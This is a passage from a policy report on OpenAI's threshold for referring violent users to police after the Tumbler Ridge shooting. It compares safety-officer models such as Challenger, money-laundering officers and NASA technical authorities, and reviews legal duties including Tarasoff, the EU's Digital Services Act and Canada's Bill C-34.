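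Some people with no stake in OpenAI find its high bar for reporting users sensible. Michael Geist, a University of Ottawa law professor who wants companies to be more open about their standards, told BetaKit that, from what he had heard, the high bar "sounds quite reasonable". He said he would be reluctant to have Google monitor emails and report on them, and he saw no significant difference with a chatbot. He was speaking in February 2026, months before a court released any of the shooter's chats.

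A high bar for calling the police is easier to defend if the company has other ways to respond. Since July 2026, parents with linked accounts get an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence. In October, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), the company said that ChatGPT would soon be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on hurting someone, and that OpenAI might pause the account if this kept happening. In June 2025, OpenAI's choice was closer to either banning the user or calling the police, so this argument is stronger now than it was when OpenAI had to decide.

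### The meeting in summer 2025

The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2026 that OpenAI staff had argued over the threshold at a meeting in the summer of 2025, the same summer the company banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account. Staff compared about ten cases to set criteria for referrals. The investigators wanted to refer more users, while the lawyers and Altman stressed privacy and the danger of over-enforcement. Hundreds of millions of people used OpenAI's service. At the time, the company typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a short summary of the Journal's report.

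Comparing cases is a sensible way to set a standard because it forces people who disagree to say which fact makes one user more dangerous than another, and it lets lawyers raise privacy concerns before anyone has a particular outcome to defend. If the meeting went as the Journal described, it is the best evidence that OpenAI's managers were trying to reach a general rule rather than just reacting to one awkward case.

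But ten cases is a small number to base a rule on. Whether a user reveals a target, a means and a time gives eight combinations, even without considering the user's age or whether the text is fiction. The meeting also complicates OpenAI's statement that Altman had no part in the Tumbler Ridge decision. That can be true even if he influenced the standard, because a chief executive who argues for a high bar affects later cases that he never sees.

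The Journal also reported two cases with opposite results. OpenAI referred one in Tennessee, unrelated to the schoolgirl's joke, and did not refer one in Texas. Any threshold has to separate cases, so different outcomes alone don't show inconsistency. But the people who decided should have been able to name the fact that was present in Tennessee and missing in Texas. If they could say only that one case felt worse, they were using the same kind of judgement as the investigators, with less knowledge of the chats.

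### What "imminent" and "credible" require

The old standard required a risk of serious physical harm to others that was both credible and imminent.

A user might type that on Friday he will shoot his supervisor at the depot with the rifle in his truck. The supervisor is the target. If the reviewer can tell that the supervisor and the depot exist, the threat is less likely to be fiction, and the police have someone to protect. The rifle is the means, and a strict reviewer would want some sign that the user owns a weapon or can get one. The target and the means mainly help the reviewer judge whether the threat is credible. Friday is the timing, which almost entirely determines whether the threat is imminent.

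Even together, a target, a weapon and a day don't prove that he means it, since a novelist could give a character all three. A sincere person can also leave any of them out. If he doesn't mention the rifle, the reviewer has a threat from someone who may be unarmed. If he doesn't mention the supervisor, the police still have a suspect and a day. If he doesn't mention Friday, he may be just as dangerous, but his case doesn't meet the threshold when it is read strictly.

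There are reasons to require that a threat be imminent, since many people who are furious today will have calmed down in a month, and a distant threat leaves time for gentler measures. But waiting makes sense only if the company can keep monitoring the user. OpenAI usually bans users who plan violence, and after a ban it may lose sight of them, as it did with the Tumbler Ridge shooter. A ban can therefore keep the company from seeing evidence that a threat has become imminent.

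The shooter attacked eight months after the ban. Even if a reviewer in June 2025 had known the exact date of the attack, they would have struggled to call it imminent in any ordinary sense. This partly defends whoever refused the referral, since they may have applied the rule correctly, but it is also a serious objection to the rule.

In the revised version, OpenAI kept both words but required less evidence for them. O'Leary described criteria that a user can meet without stating a target, means or timing, as long as there "may be potential risk of imminent violence". Read literally, a *potential risk* of imminent violence is a much lower threshold than an imminent risk. By April 2026, OpenAI was also referring to a risk of "harm to others", without the words "serious physical". That may be shorthand, but if reviewers take it literally, it lowers the threshold further.

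O'Leary's statement that the company would now refer the June 2025 account shows how much the timing test has changed. Under the new criteria, either "imminent" covers an attack many months away, or reviewers would refer the account holder because they wrongly expected an attack soon. Either way, the decision depends less on checking facts and more on judging a person. That weakens the argument for letting managers decide, which relied on a rule that anyone could apply in the same way. Investigators and behavioural experts are probably better at judging people than executives are.

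### Whether OpenAI's managers pass the test

An executive can reject a referral for a bad reason and cite the threshold afterwards. The threshold justifies the decision only if managers apply it consistently, write down why a case fell short, and later check how such cases turned out.

OpenAI's referral numbers raise doubts about its consistency. It made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, but the Journal's figure of 15 to 30 a year is a rough guide. At the new pace OpenAI would make at least 800 a year, more than 26 times as many as before. Growth in use can't explain that, because Quartz reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's weekly users already equalled 10% of the world's adults. OpenAI must be finding more threats, referring more of those it finds, or both. Yet it describes the standard in almost the same words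 as in 2025, so the phrase "imminent and credible" evidently allows very different practices.

The rise in referrals doesn't prove that the old threshold was too high. If most of the new referrals lead police to harmless people, the lawyers at the 2025 meeting were right. Some referrals were clearly more serious. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) describes a man who had typed detailed plans to kill his ex-girlfriend. He named a target and described a plan, so his case might have met a fairly strict threshold too.

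Neither O'Leary's letter nor OpenAI's April account mentions a written explanation when the company declines to refer someone. Investigators could easily write one using their "structured criteria". A note such as "no sign of timing" would let a later reader check the decision against the chats, and would be much harder to write if the real worry were bad publicity.

OpenAI has said a little more about outcomes. It claims that its referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and links to two news reports as support, one of which is about the Brazilian farmer who denies guilt. It did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. The company has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to particular measures and will decide for itself which findings are meaningful. The first report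 will cover July to December 2026, so OpenAI does not have to revisit anyone it declined to refer under the old rule.

Any harm from a strict threshold would come from those refusals. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, complained to Bond that the only people examining the safety systems are those who make money from the technology. Outside scrutiny may be starting. A headline in the AI Incident Database refers to a minister saying that Canada's AI safety institute was looking at OpenAI's protocols. The institute could learn the rule from the protocols, but to find out whether managers follow it, someone independent would have to read a sample of the cases they turned down, along with the investigators' recommendations.

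## The case for giving safety officers the final say

A reviewer who reads refused cases months later can find a bad refusal but can't undo it. One remedy is to let trained assessors make the original decision, and either bar executives from reversing it or let only an independent body do so.

The argument is that an assessor knows more about the case than an executive and has fewer competing concerns. The assessor has read the chats and compared them with many others. The executive usually gets a summary, and also has to think about lawsuits, reputation and the next product. Even an honest executive may give those worries too much weight. Taking away the executive's power to refuse solves that problem, but it also prevents refusals that would have been right.

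### The Challenger launch

The launch of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 is probably the best-documented case of managers reversing safety advice. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings in the joints between rocket segments, so that they sealed too slowly. The forecast for launch time was about 26 °F (−3 °C). On the coldest earlier launch the rings had been at 53 °F (12 °C), and hot gas had got past some of them.

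In a conference call the evening before the Challenger launch, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, advised NASA not to launch below 53 degrees. According to testimony in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, NASA's George Hardy replied that he was "appalled", but said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's team left the line to confer. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. After about half an hour, Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching. The next day the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

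The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at the urging of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center and against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". Mason and Lund remembered a calm discussion that ended in a judgement call. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the center, notes that the commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident since.

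Hardy would not go against Thiokol's advice, so it was close to binding on NASA that night. This near-veto didn't help, because the people who could change the advice worked for Thiokol, which wanted to keep NASA's business, and Lund was one of its managers as well as its head of engineering. A veto does little good if a boss or a customer can persuade the person who holds it not to use it.

The Challenger case also supports a veto less than it first appears to. Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, who ran the top two levels of the shuttle programme, never heard about the engineers' objections. Neither did the launch director, Gene Thomas, who told the commission that with that information "we wouldn't have launched". Thomas said this with hindsight, but if he was right, a reliable way to take the disagreement two levels up would have been enough to stop the launch. Boisjoly himself didn't ask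 for a veto, and testified that management had every right to hear an engineer's input and then decide.

During the call, the burden of proof was reversed. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and it couldn't. Similarly, when NASA was debating in 2024 whether Boeing's Starliner capsule could safely bring two astronauts home, some participants felt that they had to show the craft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe, according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). OpenAI's referral threshold also puts the burden on investigators to prove the danger.

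Warnings also became weaker as they passed up through management. The Rogers Commission found that as the joint problems grew over the years, NASA minimised them in management briefings. At 5 a.m. on launch day, Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the cold and that the issue was settled. If Altman took no part in the Tumbler Ridge decision, as OpenAI maintains, he may have heard as little as Lucas did about the recommendation his investigators reportedly made.

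But Challenger is a better guide to delaying the release of an AI model than to calling the police. Boisjoly recalled that nobody in the room at Thiokol spoke in favour of launching, whereas OpenAI's staff debated what to do. NASA can also try again next week if it delays a launch for a false alarm, but nobody can undo a mistaken police visit. It is therefore reasonable to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to act against a person.

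### Officers whose decisions managers can't reverse

British money-laundering law offers a closer precedent for referrals, because bank staff also have to decide when to tell the authorities about a customer. Suppose a clerk notices a customer paying in £9,000 in cash every few days without explanation. The clerk reports this to the bank's nominated officer, often called the money laundering reporting officer, who checks the report against the customer's records. If the officer then suspects money laundering, they send a suspicious activity report to the National Crime Agency, according to *Nominated Officer*, a handbook from the UK tax authority, HMRC. The officer can also ask the agency for a legal defence covering the reported transactions, and must make sure that none of them continues illegally.

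The business chooses the officer from its own staff. HMRC's *Appoint a nominated officer and train staff for money laundering supervision* advises against appointing an outside consultant. It recommends someone who is senior enough to see every customer file and can decide alone, even though the decision "could affect your customer relations". MyLawyer's *Money laundering reporting officers*, a general legal guide, says that firms authorised by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) need its approval for the appointment, and that the decision to report "must not be subject to the consent of anyone else". So a director who would rather keep a rich customer can argue with the officer but has no right to stop the report. ICAEW's *The nominated officer*, written for chartered accountants, recommends someone senior enough to enforce decisions when others challenge them, which suggests that such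 challenges happen.

The officer is personally liable under section 331 of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, which makes it a crime for an officer not to report as soon as practicable after receiving information that gives reasonable grounds for suspicion. Failing to see what the information meant is therefore not automatically a defence. The officer can plead a reasonable excuse, and the court must consider whether the officer followed guidance approved by the Treasury. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to the Gambling Commission's *Duties and responsibilities under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*. Prosecutions may be uncommon. Kingsley Napley's *Will the CPS’ decision to update its guidance mean an increase in* (2021), a law firm's commentary, described them as rare for the related offence that covers other staff.

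The agency has a record only if the officer reports. If the officer decides not to, their own note of the reasons may be the best defence if a prosecutor asks about the decision years later. That gives the officer a selfish reason to keep good notes, which an executive who turns down a referral at an AI company doesn't have.

Job security is the weak point, because the officer is still an employee. A firm that dislikes an officer's reports can presumably find a way to replace them, although an authorised firm would need the FCA to approve the successor. In November 2025 the Joint Money Laundering Steering Group (JMLSG), which writes guidance for the UK financial industry, proposed new wording on the officer's authority, autonomy and "unrestricted access to all information" needed for the job, according to Plenitude Consulting's *JMLSG Launches Consultation on Revised AML Guidance* (2025).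 More autonomy helps officers while they are in the job, but it doesn't do much to stop a firm from removing them.

The Qualified Person in EU medicines law is a better model for a product launch. When a factory finishes a batch of tablets, its Qualified Person checks that the company made and tested the batch as the rules require, and certifies this in a register. Without this certification, the company can't lawfully sell the batch. The company must keep the register up to date and available to inspectors for at least five years.

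*Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires a drug manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person at its disposal, so the manufacturer picks who does the job. A chief executive who disagrees with the Qualified Person can't sign off a batch instead. But the requirement to have at least one doesn't prevent a company that employs two from asking the second to look again. Under Article 52, EU countries enforce the Qualified Person's duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and they may suspend the person as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin. A Qualified Person who signs off a bad batch therefore risks losing the right to do the job.

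A batch stays in the warehouse until the Qualified Person signs for it, so the Qualified Person can stop a release without having to win an argument. An AI company could easily copy this by requiring a safety officer's signature before each release. The test would be harder to copy. A batch of tablets either meets its written specification or doesn't, but there is no comparably settled specification for a safe language model, so an officer with the same power would have to rely far more on personal judgement.

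### Officers who can only warn or appeal

Article 41 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces in full, takes a milder approach. The largest online platforms and search engines must have a compliance function that is independent of their operations. The company appoints an independent senior manager to head the compliance function and gives that person's name to the European Commission and the national regulator. The head reports directly to the management body (the company's top decision-makers) and can warn it about risks. Nobody can remove the head without the management body's prior approval.

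This protects the compliance head from the head of a product team but not from the management body, which can ignore a warning and then approve the compliance head's dismissal. The management body remains accountable for managing the risks and reviews its risk policies at least once a year. Article 41 does not require the compliance head to record each warning, or the management body to answer it in writing. It also creates no personal offence for the compliance head. In this report's terms, the compliance head's recommendations are advisory, though the compliance head is unusually well placed to make them.

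NASA gives its senior specialists more than a right to warn but less than a veto. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the agency created technical authorities and formal protection for dissent, and NASA (2013) traced both to the accident investigation board's findings. The technical authorities are senior specialists in engineering, safety and health. Their authority comes from the agency's Administrator, and NASA appoints and funds them separately from the projects they oversee. Under NASA's (2023) governance policy, a project manager who wants to accept a safety risk needs the relevant technical authorities to agree that it is acceptable. If human safety is at stake, the people who would take the risk must also agree.

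Anyone at NASA can also raise a Formal Dissent (called a "Dissenting Opinion" until 2020), according to NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023). The dissenter asks for the objection to go on record. Both sides write down the facts they agree on, then their positions and reasons, and present them together to the next level of management. A dissenter who is unsatisfied can appeal upward, as far as the Administrator. A manager who rejects the dissent has to explain why to the dissenter and to the managers above. The engineers at Thiokol got no such explanation, and nobody spoke when a NASA manager asked on the call whether anyone disagreed.

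A NASA project manager acting alone can't overrule a technical authority. The agency's *Waiver FAQs*, which explains an older version of the rules, describes an authority's directions on its own requirements as binding on the project unless someone takes the dispute to a higher level. But the Administrator, who wants missions to fly, heads both the project's chain of command and the technical authority's. The project manager also remains responsible for safety, so a technical authority who makes a mistake doesn't face anything like a nominated officer's criminal liability.

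Starliner tested these arrangements. Several of its thrusters failed as it approached the International Space Station in June 2024, and NASA and Boeing argued for weeks over whether its two astronauts could ride it home. When reporters asked about rumours of formal dissents, officials replied that the teams had not yet reached a position, so there was nothing to dissent from, according to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024). A procedure for appealing against decisions therefore leaves a gap, because it doesn't help much while managers are leaning one way but haven't decided.

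NASA's own investigators later found that this had happened. They wrote that programme leaders had seemed set on bringing the crew back in Starliner, that the technical authorities felt ignored, and that it took "governance intervention" to get more analysis before the final decision (reproduced in Roberto, 2026, *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*). One interviewee recalled colleagues asking, "Why bother? He’s driving in one direction and that’s what he wants." Roulette (2026) reported for Reuters that another interviewee complained that the teams had no clear path for resolving conflicts.

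NASA brought the capsule back empty, as the cautious side wanted, and the independent specialists probably deserve some of the credit. They did less well before the flight. The Space Review reported that NASA had launched the crew with the thruster problem unresolved. NASA's policy already required the technical authorities to agree that such risks were acceptable. The capsule landed safely, and none of the faults on the way down would have prevented a safe return with people aboard. The astronauts stayed in orbit until the following March to avoid a danger that never materialised. That was still a sensible choice given what NASA knew in August 2024, but it put a burden on the astronauts, as a police visit does on a harmless user.

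### A referral office at an AI company

The existing models suggest what a binding referral office might look like. In the version sketched here, managers' only role is to write the referral threshold and publish it before any case arises. A referral officer inside the company applies it. Only an outside panel of three people, such as a retired judge, a psychologist who assesses threats and a privacy lawyer, can reverse the officer's decisions.

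The company nominates the officer and the panel has to approve the choice, much as the FCA approves reporting officers. The company also needs the panel's consent to remove the officer or cut the office's budget. A public regulator appoints the panel members for fixed terms. The officer keeps a register of every case that an investigator proposes for referral, including the refused ones, with the reasons and the name of whoever argued each side. The company keeps the entries for five years and regulators can inspect them, as with records of medicine batches. The officer can lose the post for ignoring the threshold or falsifying the register, but not for an honest mistake.

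The workload looks manageable. At OpenAI's recent rate of just over two referrals a day, and with three proposals for every one that went ahead, the office would get six or seven proposals a day. At an hour each, they would take one person roughly a working day, though covering nights and weekends would require about five staff. The officer would need deputies with the same powers. JMLSG (2026) suggests permanent deputies for larger financial firms, and lets a temporary deputy stand in for up to 12 weeks a year without the regulator's prior approval. If managers contested one proposal in ten, the panel would hear about five cases a week.

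In a disputed case, a 19-year-old might spend four evenings describing to a chatbot how he would attack the warehouse that sacked him. He names the warehouse and asks when the night shift leaves, but he mentions no date or weapon and twice calls the whole thing a story. Software flags the chats, a reviewer bans the account, and on Tuesday at 10 a.m. an investigator proposes a referral.

A company lawyer objects that the chats contain no timing and no means, and that they may be fiction. The head of communications adds that reporting an aspiring novelist to the police would look terrible. If the investigator's recommendation were only advisory, either objection could end the matter, and the one about publicity might never appear in writing. Under this arrangement, both go into the register. The officer has to disregard the publicity objection because the published threshold doesn't mention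 publicity.

The officer reads the whole account, not just the flagged evenings. The only characters in the "story" are the user and a supervisor who really works at the warehouse. In the spring the user had mentioned his uncle's shotgun. At noon the officer decides to refer him, and the lawyer appeals to the panel. Nothing suggests an attack within hours, so the referral waits for up to 24 hours. If the user had written "tonight", the officer would have called the police at once and the panel would have reviewed the decision afterwards.

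The panel hears from the lawyer, the investigator and an advocate for the user. The user doesn't know any of this is happening. The panel upholds the referral by two votes to one, but removes months of unrelated conversations about his health. It also requires the company to send the chatbot's replies and the passages in which he called it a story. The replies could matter a great deal, because he might have been writing fiction.

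The police might find a loaded shotgun and a map of the warehouse, or they might find a student with a half-finished novel and frighten his family. In the second case the referral could still have been reasonable, but the officer records the outcome in the register, and each quarter the panel reads a sample of outcomes to check whether the officer refers people too readily. If the officer had refused the referral at noon, the investigator could have appealed to the same panel. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a register like this would contain a dated entry naming whoever refused the referral and giving the reason. Ten months of public argument have not produced that information.

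### Objections to the office

The officer still works for the company, and even an officer who can't be fired can miss out on a bonus or stop being invited to meetings. People can also depend on a company that doesn't employ them. NASA doesn't work for Boeing, yet Roulette reported that officials' fear of Boeing leaving the crew programme had influenced their decisions on critical issues. NASA has acknowledged that its wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts affected engineering and operational decisions. A company could also reduce the number of cases that reach the office by cutting reviewers or making its software less sensitive, so the officer would need access to dismissed flags as well as proposed referrals. The panel can make capture harder but probably can't prevent it.

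Another worry is that the officer would report too much. A nominated officer may go to prison for missing a money launderer but faces no similar penalty for reporting an innocent customer, and so will prefer to risk the second mistake. But the threat of prison hasn't led only to overreporting. The Law Commission (2019), which advises on law reform in England and Wales, discussed an international evaluation that had raised concerns about underreporting and the poor quality of reports.

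The referral office deals with over-reporting by dropping the criminal penalty and having the panel check mistaken referrals as well as mistaken refusals. But dropping the penalty makes capture easier. A nominated officer under pressure from a director can reply that keeping quiet might mean prison. A referral officer, who risks only their job, has a weaker argument. A designer has to accept more risk of either over-reporting or capture, and a weaker penalty seems better where a mistaken report can send armed police to someone's door.

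The objection about liberty is harder to answer. The officer and the panel are unelected, and their decision can lead to a search or an arrest. The executives who make these decisions now are also unelected, and the police and courts still have to make their own decisions. But police can act fast, as they did with the Tennessee schoolgirl, so a referral shouldn't be treated as a harmless tip that others will check.

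Under Article 41, the people with the final say are also accountable for the result. The referral office separates final say from accountability, because it would be unfair to blame a chief executive for a referral they had no power to stop. The panel would have to answer for mistakes instead, for example by publishing its reasons with the names removed and reporting to the regulator that appointed it.

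Even then, the panel would be enforcing a threshold that a company wrote. A nominated officer has better authority, because Parliament wrote the test for reporting a customer and the officer only applies it. An AI company can set up the office, the register and the panel itself, but only a legislature can give its safety officer a threshold that the public has had some say in.

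## The case for a legal duty to report threats

A legislature could go beyond setting the threshold that a company's safety officer applies and require the company to report serious threats. Neither the investigators nor the executives above them would then have a choice about reporting.

Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, prefers required reporting to self-regulation, OPB reported. He told The New York Times that the police should judge whether a threat is credible, and suggested that AI companies file suspicious activity reports with federal investigators as banks do, according to SFist's *ChatGPT has now been used in two high-profile violent attacks* (2026). British Columbia asked the Canadian government for a reporting requirement after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, its attorney general said in The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma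 says* (2026). The victims are suing OpenAI for negligence, asking a judge to find that the company already had a duty to act.

Marple's main argument is that a company has a reason to stay quiet, because a report to the police may reveal that its chatbot has been making a dangerous person more dangerous. That incentive is real, but Marple left OpenAI's investigations team before June 2025 and can't say whether it affected the Tumbler Ridge decision.

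A reporting duty can also bring together information held by different organisations. Police in British Columbia knew about the shooter's mental health crises and the guns in her home. According to the law professor Robert Diab, in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, she had been involuntarily hospitalised more than once, and the guns' lawful owner had petitioned to get them back. OpenAI had her chats, but nobody had both sets of information. A reporting duty would have given both to the same people, though it would not have determined how they responded.

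A duty to report threats could come from tort law or from a statute, and the two would affect managers differently. Under tort law, which deals with civil wrongs, injured people can sue, and a court decides whether the company took reasonable care. Managers still decide whether to report, but the company pays damages if they decide carelessly. Under a reporting statute, the government can penalise a company for failing to report a threat even if nobody gets hurt.

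Even a statute might not prevent executives from overruling staff if the duty to report depends on whether the company believes a threat is serious. An executive who disagrees with the investigators can maintain that the company never believed it. A duty triggered by a trained reviewer's recorded finding that the threat is serious would apply even if the executive disagreed.

### Tarasoff and the therapist's duty

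American law doesn't generally require anyone to warn a stranger about what a third person might do. Courts make exceptions for certain special relationships, and the best known comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976.

*Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) recounts how Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his clinicians that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They decided that he needed to be confined, and they alerted the campus police, who released him after he seemed rational and promised to avoid her. He then killed her. Nobody had warned Tarasoff or her family, and her parents sued.

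According to the court's opinion, the parents also alleged that a superior overruled Poddar's psychologist, Lawrence Moore, who had heard the threat. Moore had written to the campus police asking them to help detain Poddar. After the police let Poddar go, Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, asked for the letter back, told staff to destroy the copies and Moore's notes, and ordered them to take no further action to detain Poddar. The court assumed these allegations were true in order to decide whether the parents had a case.

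The court held that a therapist who determines that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The duty also applies if the therapist should have determined this by the standards of the profession. California put the duty into a statute in 1985. Since an amendment in 2013, therapists there satisfy it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. By Lior's count, 29 states now impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 allow therapists to disclose threats but don't require it, and four have neither rule.

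Tarasoff covers psychotherapists and their patients, so a court would have to extend it to apply to chatbots. Lior thinks there are good reasons to do so. An AI company can know things about a dangerous user that nobody else knows. It also makes a much weaker promise of confidentiality than a therapist does, so it gives up less by warning a victim.

That makes Altman's comparison of ChatGPT with doctors and lawyers awkward. The more a conversation with a chatbot resembles therapy, the stronger the case for imposing a therapist's obligations. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made this point in response to OpenAI's worry about users who talk to ChatGPT as they would to a therapist. He told the Times that a therapist who knows that someone will get hurt has "an obligation to warn them".

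But a therapist has met the patient, usually many times, and even trained therapists find violence hard to predict. Poddar's clinicians could also identify his one intended victim. Users often describe violence without identifying anyone, which leaves it unclear whom the company should protect. An AI company would also have to apply the duty to millions of people, while a therapist has a limited number of patients.

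Lior also worries that a duty based on knowledge could encourage companies to stop reading flagged chats, if reading them creates liability. She expects courts to reject such wilful blindness, and considers the Tumbler Ridge case relatively straightforward because software flagged the account and people reviewed it.

A lawsuit against Google may test the harder case, in which a company's systems flag a danger but no employee reads the flags. Jonathan Gavalas's father alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to kill himself, and that Google never restricted the account despite its systems flagging it 38 times in five weeks. If no employee read those flags, a court would have to decide whether Google knew about the danger, or should have. If only actual knowledge counted, a company that reviews its flags carefully would face more liability than one that ignores them.

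### What the statutes require and permit

The US Stored Communications Act generally prohibits providers of electronic communication services from giving the contents of customers' messages to the government. It permits disclosure if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury "requires disclosure without delay". Van Dort (2026), in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, found nothing in the Act or any other US law that requires a provider to report a credible threat of violence. Canada's private-sector privacy law also permits emergency disclosures without requiring them, and she concluded that OpenAI broke neither country's law by staying silent.

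It is unsettled whether the Act covers chatbots. When OpenAI cited it as a reason to keep the shooter's chats sealed, Judge Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to Bot Mutiny. If the Act doesn't apply, it did not prevent a referral, and even if it does, OpenAI could have used the emergency exception in June 2025, provided the company believed there was an emergency.

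That proviso could matter more under OpenAI's revised criteria, under which the company now refers some users who have given no target, means or timing. Weaker evidence of urgency makes it harder to say that the emergency requires disclosure "without delay". If a legislature wanted companies to report less urgent threats, it would probably have to widen the exception as well as create the duty. Otherwise, one law could require a report that another prohibits.

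US law already requires, rather than just permits, providers to report child sexual abuse material. A provider with actual knowledge of such material must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure to report, and more for later ones. Providers don't have to search for the material. The law applies to chatbot companies in practice, and OpenAI makes roughly 700 reports a day. But it doesn't require companies to report a user who threatens to shoot someone.

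Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to promptly inform the police or judicial authorities if it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. The article applies to hosting services of any size, although Van Dort describes it as a duty on large online platforms.

"Suspicion" is a much lower threshold than "imminent and credible risk", and Article 18 doesn't require an attack to be imminent. If the shooter had lived in France and Article 18 had covered her chats, the alarm among OpenAI's employees might well have been enough to require a report. An executive who wanted to refuse would have had to argue that the chats didn't even raise a suspicion, which would have been difficult when the company had just banned her for "furtherance of violent activities".

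Whether Article 18 covers a chat with ChatGPT is less clear. The EU defines hosting as storing, at a user's request, information the user provides. ChatGPT stores the user's messages, which fits, but it also writes replies, and people mostly use it to get answers, not to store text. OpenAI has published reports under the Digital Services Act, so it evidently accepts that the Act covers some of what it does, but that doesn't settle whether it has to report a threat in a private chat.

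### The dispute over duty in the Tumbler Ridge cases

OpenAI's motion to dismiss relies on the limits of Tarasoff. According to Bot Mutiny, the company told the court that it doesn't have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens "a readily identifiable person". That argument contains two defences, that OpenAI isn't a therapist and that the shooter hadn't identified the people she later killed.

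The second defence may be harder for the victims to overcome. They say OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat against real people. But the places the shooter discussed before the ban were a mall in Edmonton and an office complex in Calgary, not a school in Tumbler Ridge. Courts since Tarasoff have disagreed about how closely a threat must identify the eventual victim. Lior notes that some require only that the harm was foreseeable, while others require a closer connection. Under the stricter approach, the victims would probably need the court to recognise a new duty to tell the police about a dangerous person, whoever the target might be.

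The victims also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the attack through ChatGPT's replies. A company that adds to a danger can be liable even though it may have had no duty to warn anyone had it only known of the danger. OpenAI could therefore win the argument about warning the police and still have to defend the chatbot's behaviour. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese report on the motion, notes that the no-duty defence does not deny what the chatbot wrote.

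According to the same report, OpenAI made these arguments in a motion it filed several weeks before December. A less redacted version became public on 7 December, which some outlets gave as the filing date.

OpenAI also wants the cases out of California. In its September motions, it argued that British Columbia's courts and jurors are best placed to decide questions about the province's police, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools, Weichel reported. It added that the witnesses and records are there. That is true for the attack and the police response, but the emails and most of the witnesses that could show who at OpenAI turned down a referral are presumably at the company, which is based in California. If the cases moved, Tarasoff would also lose much of its force, because a Canadian judge could consider the decision but wouldn't have to follow it.

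The two sides were still arguing over the move in early December, and no court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty. The hearing on 11 February 2027 is on a motion to dismiss, for which a court generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether the law would then give them a claim. The judge won't decide then whether Altman or anyone else overruled the investigators. If the case proceeds, the plaintiffs will still have to prove their allegations.

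A ruling would matter beyond this case because OpenAI is making a similar argument in Florida, where a woman has sued over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### What Canada has proposed

Within weeks of the shooting, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for national rules on when AI companies should contact the police. Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, said the government would step in if OpenAI didn't make changes. OpenAI then gave the AI minister, Evan Solomon, several assurances. One, according to Diab, was that it would review past cases under its new protocols to see whether it should report any of them. That review could have uncovered other mistaken refusals to report, but it was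 voluntary.

The government introduced its own proposal, Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. It would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate social media and AI chatbots. The bill's definition of a chatbot service probably covers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to arcanistzed's personal newsletter piece *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*.

The bill contains no duty to report threats to the police. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. The law firm DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes this rule as almost certainly a response to Tumbler Ridge. A user who is frightened by their own thoughts might accept the help, but one who has already decided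 to attack can close the window, and nobody else will know. It is also uncertain whether the rule would apply to a user who often presents violence as fiction or as a hypothetical, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did.

The bill relies on disclosure to regulate referrals to the police. According to Geist (2026), companies would have to publish digital safety plans that include "the criteria and processes, if any" they use to decide whether to notify the police, and the number and circumstances of notifications. Because of the words "if any", a company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so. A later statutory review would recommend whether to make notification compulsory.

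Sharma said the bill fell short of what the province had asked for, though she wanted Parliament to pass it quickly. She said the minister responsible, Marc Miller, had told her the government wanted guidelines on platforms' responsibility to report certain content. Guidelines could eventually give companies a common standard, but their managers would still apply it.

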